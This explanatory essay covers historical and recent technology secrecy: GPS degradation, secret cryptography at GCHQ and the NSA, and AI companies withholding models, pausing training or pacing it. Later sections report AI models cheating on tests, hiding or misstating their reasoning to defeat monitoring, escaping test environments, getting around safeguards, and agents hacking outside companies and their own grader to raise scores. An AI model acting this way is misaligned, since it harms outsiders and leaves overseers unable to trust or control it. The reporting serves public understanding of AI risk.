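In March 1990 the US Department of Defense began deliberately adding timing errors to the civilian GPS signal, under a policy called Selective Availability. Military receivers had a key to remove the errors, but others were only accurate to within 100 metres 95 percent of the time. The department soon had to suspend the policy because it had too few military receivers for the Gulf War and had bought thousands of civilian ones for its troops.

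Surveyors already knew how to cancel such an error without the key. Suppose a receiver at a lighthouse, whose position is known exactly, should be 21,000,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal makes the distance look like 21,000,060 metres. A transmitter at the lighthouse broadcasts the 60-metre correction, and nearby ships subtract it from their own readings for that satellite. This removes almost all of the error because it affects the lighthouse and the ships equally. The error changes constantly, so the transmitter sends a new correction every few seconds.

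The US Coast Guard began broadcasting such corrections along the coasts and declared the service operational in January 1996. The corrections also removed natural errors, such as signal delays in the upper atmosphere, so a ship near a beacon could determine its position more accurately than a soldier with an uncorrected military receiver. The Federal Aviation Administration was building a similar system for aircraft. Both agencies then belonged to the Department of Transportation, which was therefore paying to remove an error that the Defense Department added deliberately.

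Selective Availability therefore mostly inconvenienced people with one cheap receiver, while a hostile government could set up its own correction stations. President Clinton had promised in 1996 to end the practice within ten years, and he ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) cited the benefits to transport, science and business. It added that threat assessments predicted little harm to national security, and that the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in one region without degrading them everywhere. GPS was also a large market, which the White House fact sheet *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put at $8 billion and projected to double in three years.

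The National Geodetic Survey, the federal mapping agency, measured the change at a station in Kentucky. While the error was on, 95 percent of a day's readings fell within 45 metres of the true position. On 2 May, 95 percent fell within 6.3 metres. This roughly sevenfold improvement was smaller than the official 100-metre limit would suggest, because the error was usually below that limit.

Ending Selective Availability did not fully reassure civilian users, since the US government could have restarted it. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature, according to its page *Selective Availability*. By then European governments were building a rival system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on a signal that the American military controlled.

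### A British secret that lasted about three years

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to carry safely from one to the other. Public-key cryptography removes the need for a courier. Each person has a public key, which anyone may use to lock a message, and a private key, which is the only key that can unlock it.

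A toy version starts with the prime numbers 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The owner publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 private. To send 4, a stranger multiplies three 4s together to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner multiplies seven 31s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private 7. Real keys use products hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to split.

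James Ellis, of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, had the basic idea in 1969. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* traces it to a Bell Labs paper about hiding speech under noise that the receiver could remove. Ellis wrote a secret report in January 1970 but had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, essentially the method above. In early 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out how two people could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent.

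Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, knew nothing of the British work when they published the idea of public keys and Williamson's kind of key exchange in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found their version of Cocks's method in 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had come up with a related scheme in 1974.

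GCHQ did not admit any of this until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ then began releasing six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. By then, public-key cryptography was protecting purchases on the web. The last twenty years of secrecy had preserved no technical lead and had only kept the British inventors from getting credit.

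Britain did little with public-key cryptography while it alone had the idea. The computers of the time were too slow to make it convenient. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British also failed to see it as a way of managing keys and never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The claim about managing keys is doubtful, because Ellis later wrote that the burden of distributing keys had prompted his work, and O'Reilly likewise says his motive was the same as Diffie and Hellman's. The claim about signatures is fair. Singh (1999) recounts in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that when Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis conceded that the outsiders had done much more with the discovery than GCHQ had.

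### An American secret that lasted about sixteen

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It scrambles a message in repeated rounds, using fixed tables called S-boxes. IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had been involved in the design, and many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

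In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published a general way of attacking such ciphers called *differential cryptanalysis*. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Patterns that appear more often than they would by chance give clues about the key. DES resisted this method suspiciously well. To break it this way, an attacker would need the cipher's owner to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of messages chosen by the attacker.

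The Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted differential cryptanalysis because IBM's designers knew about the method by 1974, as did the NSA. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained the secrecy in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. If IBM had published its reasons for choosing the cipher's tables, readers could have worked out the method, which was powerful against many other ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet to protect the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. SolarSPELL cites the journalist Steven Levy, who reports that the NSA had asked IBM to keep the method secret.

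The critics had therefore been wrong about the tables. The NSA and IBM had given the public the protection and kept the knowledge behind it. Cipher designers elsewhere got neither, and some of the resulting harm is on record. With about 2,000 chosen messages, Biham and Shamir could break the standard version of FEAL, a cipher that engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987. The benefit of the secret is unknown, because nobody outside the agencies can tell how much foreign traffic the NSA read by the same method before 1990.

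### Why one secret outlived the other

| Discovery | Known in secret | Found again in public | Time exclusive | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public keys | January 1970 | November 1976 | almost 7 years | 1997 |
| Method later called RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years | about 1992 |

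*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* gives 18 years for the last of these, but it counts to the date when IBM's team admitted what it knew. The lead had ended two years earlier, when Biham and Shamir published the technique.

Outsiders' reasons for looking explain the difference better than the size of the field does. Very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the mid-1970s, yet they found public keys within about three years of the British methods. Businesses were starting to connect their computers, and couriers could not carry keys between thousands of strangers. Diffie, Hellman and Merkle were all working on this problem, which was plain to anyone who thought about such networks.

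Differential cryptanalysis is useful mainly to people who break or design ciphers. For years the obvious cipher for academics to attack was DES, which IBM had designed to withstand this method. Anyone who tried an early version of it on DES would have had little success, and this helped keep the method secret. In the late 1980s, FEAL and other weaker ciphers gave researchers easier targets, and the method became public soon afterwards.

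This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two secrets, and luck may have mattered as much. In 1974 neither agency could have predicted which of its discoveries would stay secret. As far as anyone knows, both secrets ended through independent discovery, not through a spy or a leak, so tighter security would not have prolonged either. The NSA had no authority over the two mathematicians in Israel who rediscovered its secret.

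### Weaknesses found by AI

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two improved attacks on cryptographic methods. Its researchers had found them with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected users. Anthropic described the attacks openly because neither affected any system in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed later discoveries that did affect some cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials have not named the affected systems.

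Private talks had been going on since the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government their progress was much faster than expected. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that they had, Anthropic since October and Google since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

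On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that mentioned no pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

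Reuters's sources said the NSA was by then considering stricter rules, which might require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and might give the agency the first look at significant findings. The agency had shown the proposals to the companies, but by 7 December it was unclear whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

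Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer at MIT, accepts part of this in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since their owners need time to repair them, but she opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. The joint statement cites this argument, although both companies had reportedly stopped the work she was defending.

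The history of DES is the best argument against her view, because a mathematical discovery did stay within a small group for sixteen years. But the conditions that protected it are missing now. IBM had strengthened DES before anyone outside could attack it, whereas the systems with the new weaknesses are already in use. Two companies also found weaknesses separately within "recent months". They may not have found the same ones, and they have withheld the exact dates, but their findings give little reason to think a third group would need sixteen years.

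The reported pause covered cryptography, while the companies kept developing their models in general. One of Reuters's sources complained that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. But a delay in cryptography does not necessarily shorten the general lead by the same amount. A Chinese laboratory with an equally capable model would still need to apply it to the right problem and have enough computing power and people who could recognise a result.

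The announcements may have helped with the first of these. In 1942 a Soviet physicist could infer from the silence about fission only that the Americans had a secret. In December 2026 officials confirmed that there was something to find. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how, within days, outside experts were searching the NSA's guidance for hints about where to look. The government could hardly have avoided this, because it had to give organisations some reason to replace their encryption quickly.

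Secrecy is worthwhile because it allows time to replace the vulnerable systems. The new weaknesses do not affect the newer standards, called post-quantum cryptography, so the secret has to last only until the old systems are gone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that federal agencies have deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. A secret that lasted as long as differential cryptanalysis did would cover all of these dates, but one that lasted as long as Cocks's would run out in 2030, and the AI companies' findings may not stay secret even that long. NIST, the agency that sets civilian standards, has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

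Withholding the findings is easier to defend than stopping the research. A pause leaves less for a spy to steal, and VandeHei notes that the companies are largely responsible for policing their own security. But Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". A pause also stops American researchers from testing the replacements, on which everyone will soon depend, while anyone abroad who ignores the pause can test them freely.

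Secrecy also protects messages that adversaries have copied, which a quick switch to new encryption cannot do. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Each extra year before a rival finds the weaknesses protects those messages for another year.

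## What happened when AI companies withheld finished systems?

The secrecy over cryptography in 2026 covered research findings, but AI companies have also withheld finished systems, starting with face search in 2011. Rivals usually offered something similar within 18 months, though they took much longer to offer face search.

### Face search

On 31 May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, told a technology conference that Google had built face recognition technology but "withheld it", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* The Star Tribune reported that he told an audience in Minnesota the system could identify the people in a photograph of a room. It had an even chance of recognising someone who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online.

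Schmidt gave several reasons for holding back Google's face recognition system. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, says in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology* that Google worried about what a dictator might do with it. According to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), he also feared that if face recognition became popular, governments would pass sweeping laws with unintended consequences. Hattem (2014), in *Google*, quotes him as saying that releasing such a product by mistake would be "a real disaster to the company", because critics watched Google so closely. Concern for the public and for Google therefore led to the same decision. It also cost Google fairly little, since its search and advertising business did not depend on identifying strangers.

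Facebook built similar tools. Hill watched a video of an engineer wearing a baseball cap with a smartphone fixed to the brim. The phone called out the name of the person he looked at. Facebook employees also had a face recognition app, reportedly as early as 2015. The company told VentureBeat (2019) that the app could recognise only employees and any of their friends who had switched on face recognition.

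Two start-ups founded in 2017 had fewer scruples about releasing face-search tools. PimEyes, from Poland, let anyone upload a photograph and find other pictures of the same face. Clearview AI, from New York, sold a similar service to the police. BuzzFeed News has data on searches by American agencies from 2018 onwards. Hill exposed Clearview in January 2020. By then the company claimed to have copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement*.

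Google's technology therefore had no public equivalent for about six years. Experts at first assumed that Clearview had made a technical breakthrough, but Hill found that programmers had by then shared good face recognition software openly and that billions of photographs could be collected online. Clearview did what larger companies had been unwilling to do, partly with photographs from those companies' own websites. Several of them sent letters demanding that it stop, but none had sued when Hill described this.

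*'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) reported that analysts expected competition to force the large companies to release face search too. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has come close to doing so. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected face recognition for its smart glasses, but The Information reported that the company later took it up again. *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (Biometric Update) described an internal memo noting that privacy groups would be busy with other matters. In June 2026 WIRED found code for the feature in an app on 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later but denied that the article was the reason (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Meta seems to have worried more about a public outcry than about losing customers to Clearview.

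### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI feared that people would use this version to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

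But OpenAI also published a paper explaining how it had built GPT-2. It had collected text from eight million web pages and trained a large network to predict the next word, and anyone with enough computing power could do the same. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. On 20 August it released a version half the size of the largest. It wrote that coordination among developers was "difficult, but possible", because nobody had yet published a model as big as its own.

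Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published one. Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. They argued that others could easily repeat their work and that people trying to detect machine-written text needed such models to test their methods on.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey, people had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized version, so OpenAI thought that releasing the full model added little danger. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. Propagandists may have found GPT-2 too unreliable to be useful, and a model of that size had been available since August.

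From June 2020, OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved customers send it text over the internet. The company said this would make misuse easier to stop and help pay for its research. Restricting access this way also hides the model's parameters from rivals, so a company gives up much less than it would by keeping the model off the market.

### Google's chatbots

Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, in 2017. Google began using it in its search engine in 2019 and in 2020 trained LaMDA, a model that could hold a conversation. It described LaMDA publicly in May 2021, but by the autumn of 2022 it had let only small groups try limited demonstrations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers treated ChatGPT as a threat to the company's existence and called in the two founders,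 who had stepped back from daily work. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

Showalter and Edelson, who use LaMDA as an example of "Captured Innovation", think Google was protecting its search business. Google already had most of the search market, so a better way to answer questions could win it few new customers. A chatbot could easily lose Google money, because it gives one answer where a search page has room for many advertisements. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Chatbot answers also cost more to produce. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in early 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

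Google's managers gave a different reason. In December 2022 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. Their fear was reasonable. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after its launch that November because it wrote convincing nonsense. In February 2023 Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

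Google's handling of its image generator helps separate the two explanations. In May 2022 it announced Imagen, which made pictures from written descriptions, but declined to release it because of possible misuse and social bias. OpenAI, Midjourney and Stability AI all opened image generators to the public that year while Google waited. Image generation did not threaten search advertising, so Google was cautious even where it had no existing product to protect. It might well have delayed LaMDA even if it had no search business.

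Google quickly dropped that caution once a rival appeared. Bard still made things up when it was released, so Google had not been waiting to fix that problem. It had been able to wait because nobody else offered a popular chatbot, but once ChatGPT did, waiting meant risking the loss of customers. This also explains why Google has not followed Clearview into face search, because Clearview sells mainly to the police and takes no customers from Google.

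Google lost some of its best researchers because it held back LaMDA. The engineers who led the project left in 2021, frustrated that they could not release it, and by 2023 everyone who wrote the transformer paper had left too. Two of the engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring the two back.

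Google recovered from its late start. Its search revenue kept growing, and by April 2026 its Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of Anthropic's best model on a test of graduate-level science questions. But Google had an enormous income, its own AI chips and more data than almost anyone else, so few other companies could have caught up in the same way.

### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its leaders worried that a release would set off a race and leave less time to make such systems safe. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the models already available had narrowed.

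The replacement effect cannot explain this decision, because Anthropic had no older product to protect. That makes it a clearer case of restraint for safety's sake than LaMDA, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by six to nine months at most, because ChatGPT started one anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the decision had been very expensive and had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. This is plausible, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months and is still famous. But Anthropic was a small company with much less computing power than OpenAI, and it might have struggled to serve that many users even if it had released its chatbot first.

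### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models before long, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix the flaws first.

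Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, participants would pay, so Anthropic would still earn some income from it.

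Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it over the internet to crash any machine running OpenBSD. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

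Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser that developers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for security work, but that did not prevent the danger, because the model's skill came from general training in coding and reasoning.

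Developers had repaired the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws by the time of the announcement, but 99 percent of the flaws found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For many of these, Anthropic published only a hash, a digital fingerprint of a text, which it can later use to prove what it knew in April without having revealed the details. The physicists of 1940 sought similar proof when they asked journals to record the dates of papers but delay printing them.

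Maintainers could not repair flaws as quickly as AI could find them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used program curl, as saying he was already spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Keeping a model from attackers for a few months helps only to the extent that maintainers like Stenberg can use the time to fix flaws.

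Critics suspected the announcement was also marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it with the publicity around GPT-2 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. It points out that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model was ahead of its competitors'. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* made a broader complaint in June, when both companies were preparing to go public.

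Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but he thought the caution was justified. He found in OpenBSD's public records a fix dated 25 March 2026 to code that was about 27 years old, as Anthropic had described, so the danger was real even if Anthropic gained from talking about it. The publicity was also useful because software companies needed to be persuaded that many bug reports were coming.

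Anthropic said in April that it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models like Mythos Preview widely. By early September it was already updating Mythos and a newer model, Fable, after users complained about cost, data sharing and too many refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). By 6 October, Anthropic had moved from limiting access to one model to limiting the use of its models for hacking. That day it let qualified security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block dangerous requests.

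OpenAI took the same approach in August, when it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, which is close to what Anthropic had reported of Mythos Preview. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level and that the company would soon release it broadly, but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

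The defenders in Project Glasswing had less than five months before Anthropic's nearest rival, OpenAI, announced a comparable model, Astra. Their head start may have been shorter, because OpenAI had Astra before announcing it, and security researchers already thought highly of its earlier GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's restraint worked better than Google's had in 2022, because OpenAI also chose to limit access to the same ability, so an attacker still couldn't get the full version of either model simply by paying for it.

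### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, known only as Model 2, which it did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it often trains experimental versions for its own research, so withholding Model 2 was not necessarily an act of restraint. But Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, running agents and generating data.

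By November some employees wanted their company never to release its strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and staff had found these difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

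Part of their concern was that safety tests were becoming less reliable. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version. A company that used such tests to decide whether to release a model could therefore make the wrong decision without knowing it.

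These sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most staff at two large companies think. But Fortune (2026) had already quoted an AI researcher who said concern was greatest among senior employees. He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training one recent model to improve security. It also warned that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

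Recent incidents support that warning. During internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm through its own actions, and outside researchers have less chance to notice its flaws.

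Withholding a model also does little to slow its owner, because an unreleased model can help build the next one. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software in May 2026, according to The Next Web. By contrast, AT&T earned nothing from the answering machine while it sat in a laboratory, and Gilead gained nothing from TAF during the years it wasn't developing the drug.

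Suppose a new model lets researchers work 25% faster. A company that keeps it private for a year gets 15 months of work done in that time, while its rivals get 12. If the company had sold the model, rivals could have used it too, so withholding it adds three months to the company's lead. In practice the gain would be smaller, since rivals have good models of their own and the company loses sales that would help pay for computing power. Still, a company can stop releasing models and continue to pull ahead, so a halt to releases is a much weaker restraint than a pledge to slow training.

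Some insiders suggested to Mills that the companies could keep their best models to themselves and sell products made with them, for example in science and mathematics. This would remove much of the commercial pressure to release the models. It would also make withholding them weaker evidence of caution, because the companies would give up much less revenue by doing so.

The table shows how long it took someone else to publicly offer or announce a comparable system. For LaMDA, the time starts at the public announcement, although Google had trained the model the year before.

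| System held back | Leader had it by | Comparable system from others | Time | What the leader did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face recognition | May 2011 | PimEyes and Clearview AI, founded in 2017 | about 6 years | Did not release a face search engine |
| Full GPT-2 | February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months | Released it in November 2019 |
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 months | Released Bard in March 2023 |
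| First version of Claude | Spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 to 9 months | Released Claude in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, announced as "critical" in September 2026 | under 5 months | Widened access for security professionals in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | August 2026 | Not known | Not known | Kept it for internal use |

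## Can an AI company slow its own development?

An AI company that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one. To slow its own progress, it has to delay training new models or use its existing ones less. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised years ago to hold back under certain conditions. Anthropic dropped its main promise in February 2026 but still delayed its next model that November.

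### Promises made in advance

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. A typical trigger would be a better than even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

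This clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it never requires OpenAI to give up a lead. OpenAI also decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are. In late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, which some observers thought was ahead. Outsiders could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise, because only OpenAI can declare that the condition has been met.

Anthropic's promise also applied to a company in the lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

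On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked, improve the rest and make the company's decisions more transparent. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

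Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes this passage. It also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

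This argument is good when a less careful rival is close behind. But every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The comparison is imperfect because a company that thinks its next model might cause a catastrophe has a reason to stop even if nobody else does.

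Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. But a promise to pause is useful to other people only if the company keeps it when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because competitors would have gained ground during a pause.

### The case for pacing

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in September, after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet.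 Some of these accounts may describe the same pause. In any case, OpenAI interrupted its training before Anthropic did, but only after something had gone wrong.

In July, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter. In September he wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

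On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for *pacing*, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building better AI systems. This is called *recursive self-improvement*, and Amodei feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

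His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his personal judgement, but the incident showed that agents could attack outsiders without anyone asking them to.

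He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

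Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which make a slowdown easier to verify but don't cause one, so the essay did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. This may help explain why rivals found it easy to support. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours.

Amodei rejects a full halt. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later systems. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that a halt is infeasible and undesirable because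 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

The second essay appeared on 30 November and announced actual delays. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model that month but put it off until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

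Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, notes that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work then, and that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

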